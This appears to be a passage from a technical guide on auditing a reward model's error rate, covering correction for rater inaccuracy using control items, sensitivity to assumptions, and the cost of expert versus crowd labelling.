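On February 12, the totals are 220 disagreements in 800 audit pairs (27.5%) and 459 correct answers on 570 controls (80.5%). The corrected error rate is

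(0.275 + 0.805 − 1) / (2 × 0.805 − 1) = 13.1%

and the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 19.6%. The estimate is below 15.5%, so the reward model passes if the lawyer's check finds no problem.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding a few imaginary labels to each count to make such intervals more reliable in small samples. Doing so here moves the estimate by less than 0.1 points. Correcting for rater mistakes matters far more. In the paper's simulations, intervals based on uncorrected counts almost never contained the true value.

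The other checks show nothing unusual. Raters disagree with the reward model on 26% of pairs when its choice comes first and 29% when it comes second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They get 80% of the controls right in the first week and 81% in the second, with no sign of fatigue. In 60 pairs where the raters and the reward model agreed, the lawyer finds 2 where both were wrong, about as many as we would expect if their mistakes were independent. If raters had caught only 65% of the reward model's errors, the same labels would have meant a real error rate of about 27%, and the lawyer would have found about eight such pairs.

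The best estimate of the error rate is above 10%, and the interval includes 15%, so the pass doesn't show that the rate is 10% or less. Twelve more disagreements would have changed the verdict to a fail. So would twelve more correct answers on the controls, because rater mistakes would then explain less of the disagreement. The auditor should therefore give the developer the interval and both counts along with the verdict.

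### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The second column gives the total number of labels needed to keep both risks within their limits, with the same mix of audit and control pairs. The plan's 1,370 labels include a small reserve. The last two columns show how the planned audit would perform at its final look if the auditor didn't adjust it.

| Change | Labels needed (about) | Good reward model fails | Bad reward model passes |
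|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 4% | 9% |
| q is 90% | 530 | 0.3% | 2% |
| q is 75% | 2,070 | 9% | 14% |
| q is 70% | 3,490 | 15% | 20% |
| Rejectable rate is 15% | 5,330 | 4% | 56% |
| Rejectable rate is 30% | 310 | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Raters get 85% of controls right but 80% of audit pairs | More labels don't help | 53% | 0.1% |
| Raters get 75% of controls right but 80% of audit pairs | More labels don't help | Under 0.1% | 64% |

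The gap between the acceptable and rejectable rates has the largest effect on the number of labels. The assumption about the difficulty of the controls is more dangerous, because extra labels can't correct a mismatch. Even a 2-point mismatch, with 82% on the controls, would raise the risk of failing a good reward model from 4% to 16%.

Mismatches of this size do happen. For *Play Favorites* (2025), annotators rated chatbot responses and got more than 97% of the deliberately easy attention checks right. Against expert ratings, their accuracy averaged 91% and was only 84% for helpfulness. If an auditor set q to 97% when the raters were 84% accurate, a reward model with a 10% error rate would appear to have a 21% error rate.

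Another weakness of the controls in this audit is that an older policy wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on who wrote the answers. Fiedler measured AI judges by J, which equals 2q − 1 when a judge has the same accuracy q on right and wrong answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one language model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Human judges may vary less, but the auditor should still replace old controls with fresh ones whenever the lawyer has time.

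The plan also assumes that raters are equally accurate whether the reward model is right or wrong. Lee and colleagues' formula allows a separate accuracy for each case. Measuring both would raise the total from about 1,300 labels to 1,760, with about 15% of the controls chosen from pairs the reward model gets wrong.

### When experts cost less

If the lawyer judged the audit pairs directly, every label would match the reference judgement and the audit would need no controls. The formula gives 102 pairs. An exact plan with 110 pairs, which fails the reward model at 17 or more errors, has an alpha just under 5% and a beta of about 9%. At four minutes each, the 110 pairs would take the lawyer a little over seven hours, compared with 91 hours for ordinary raters.

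*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports paying online annotators about $18 an hour. At that rate, the 1,370 ordinary labels cost about $1,640. The ordinary audit also needs the lawyer to check 60 agreements, so using the lawyer for everything takes only 50 more of the lawyer's verdicts and is cheaper at any fee below about $490 an hour. Without those 60 checks, the break-even fee would be about $224 an hour.

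*JudgmentBench* (2026) valued the time of experts from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of annotators from the data company Snorkel AI at $125. The expert audit is much cheaper than using ordinary raters if experts charge $125 an hour, but more expensive if they charge $1,000. An auditor without an archive of controls should almost always choose the experts, because 570 new expert verdicts for the controls would cost five times as much as the whole expert audit.

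This comparison treats one lawyer's opinion as the reference, but experts often disagree. *Whose Gold?* examined one dataset in which two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of items, though the task allowed ties. If a panel of three lawyers has to judge every pair, the break-even fee falls to about $165 an hour. Experts who are only 95% accurate need about 325 labels, including controls to measure their accuracy. Leaving aside the check of 60 agreements, they are worth hiring at up to four times the ordinary rate.

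Better ordinary raters can also save money. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with local students on a language task. The researchers had to disregard 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. The students cost $68.75 per 100 answers and were right 80.8% of the time. The paper's cost figures imply that the crowdworkers were right about 68.5% of the time. At the original $40.98, the crowdworkers were cheaper per correct answer, but an audit like this one would need about 4,160 labels from raters as accurate as they were, compared with 1,210 from raters as accurate as the students. At the prices per usable answer, the audit would cost about $3,880 with the crowdworkers and $830 with the students.
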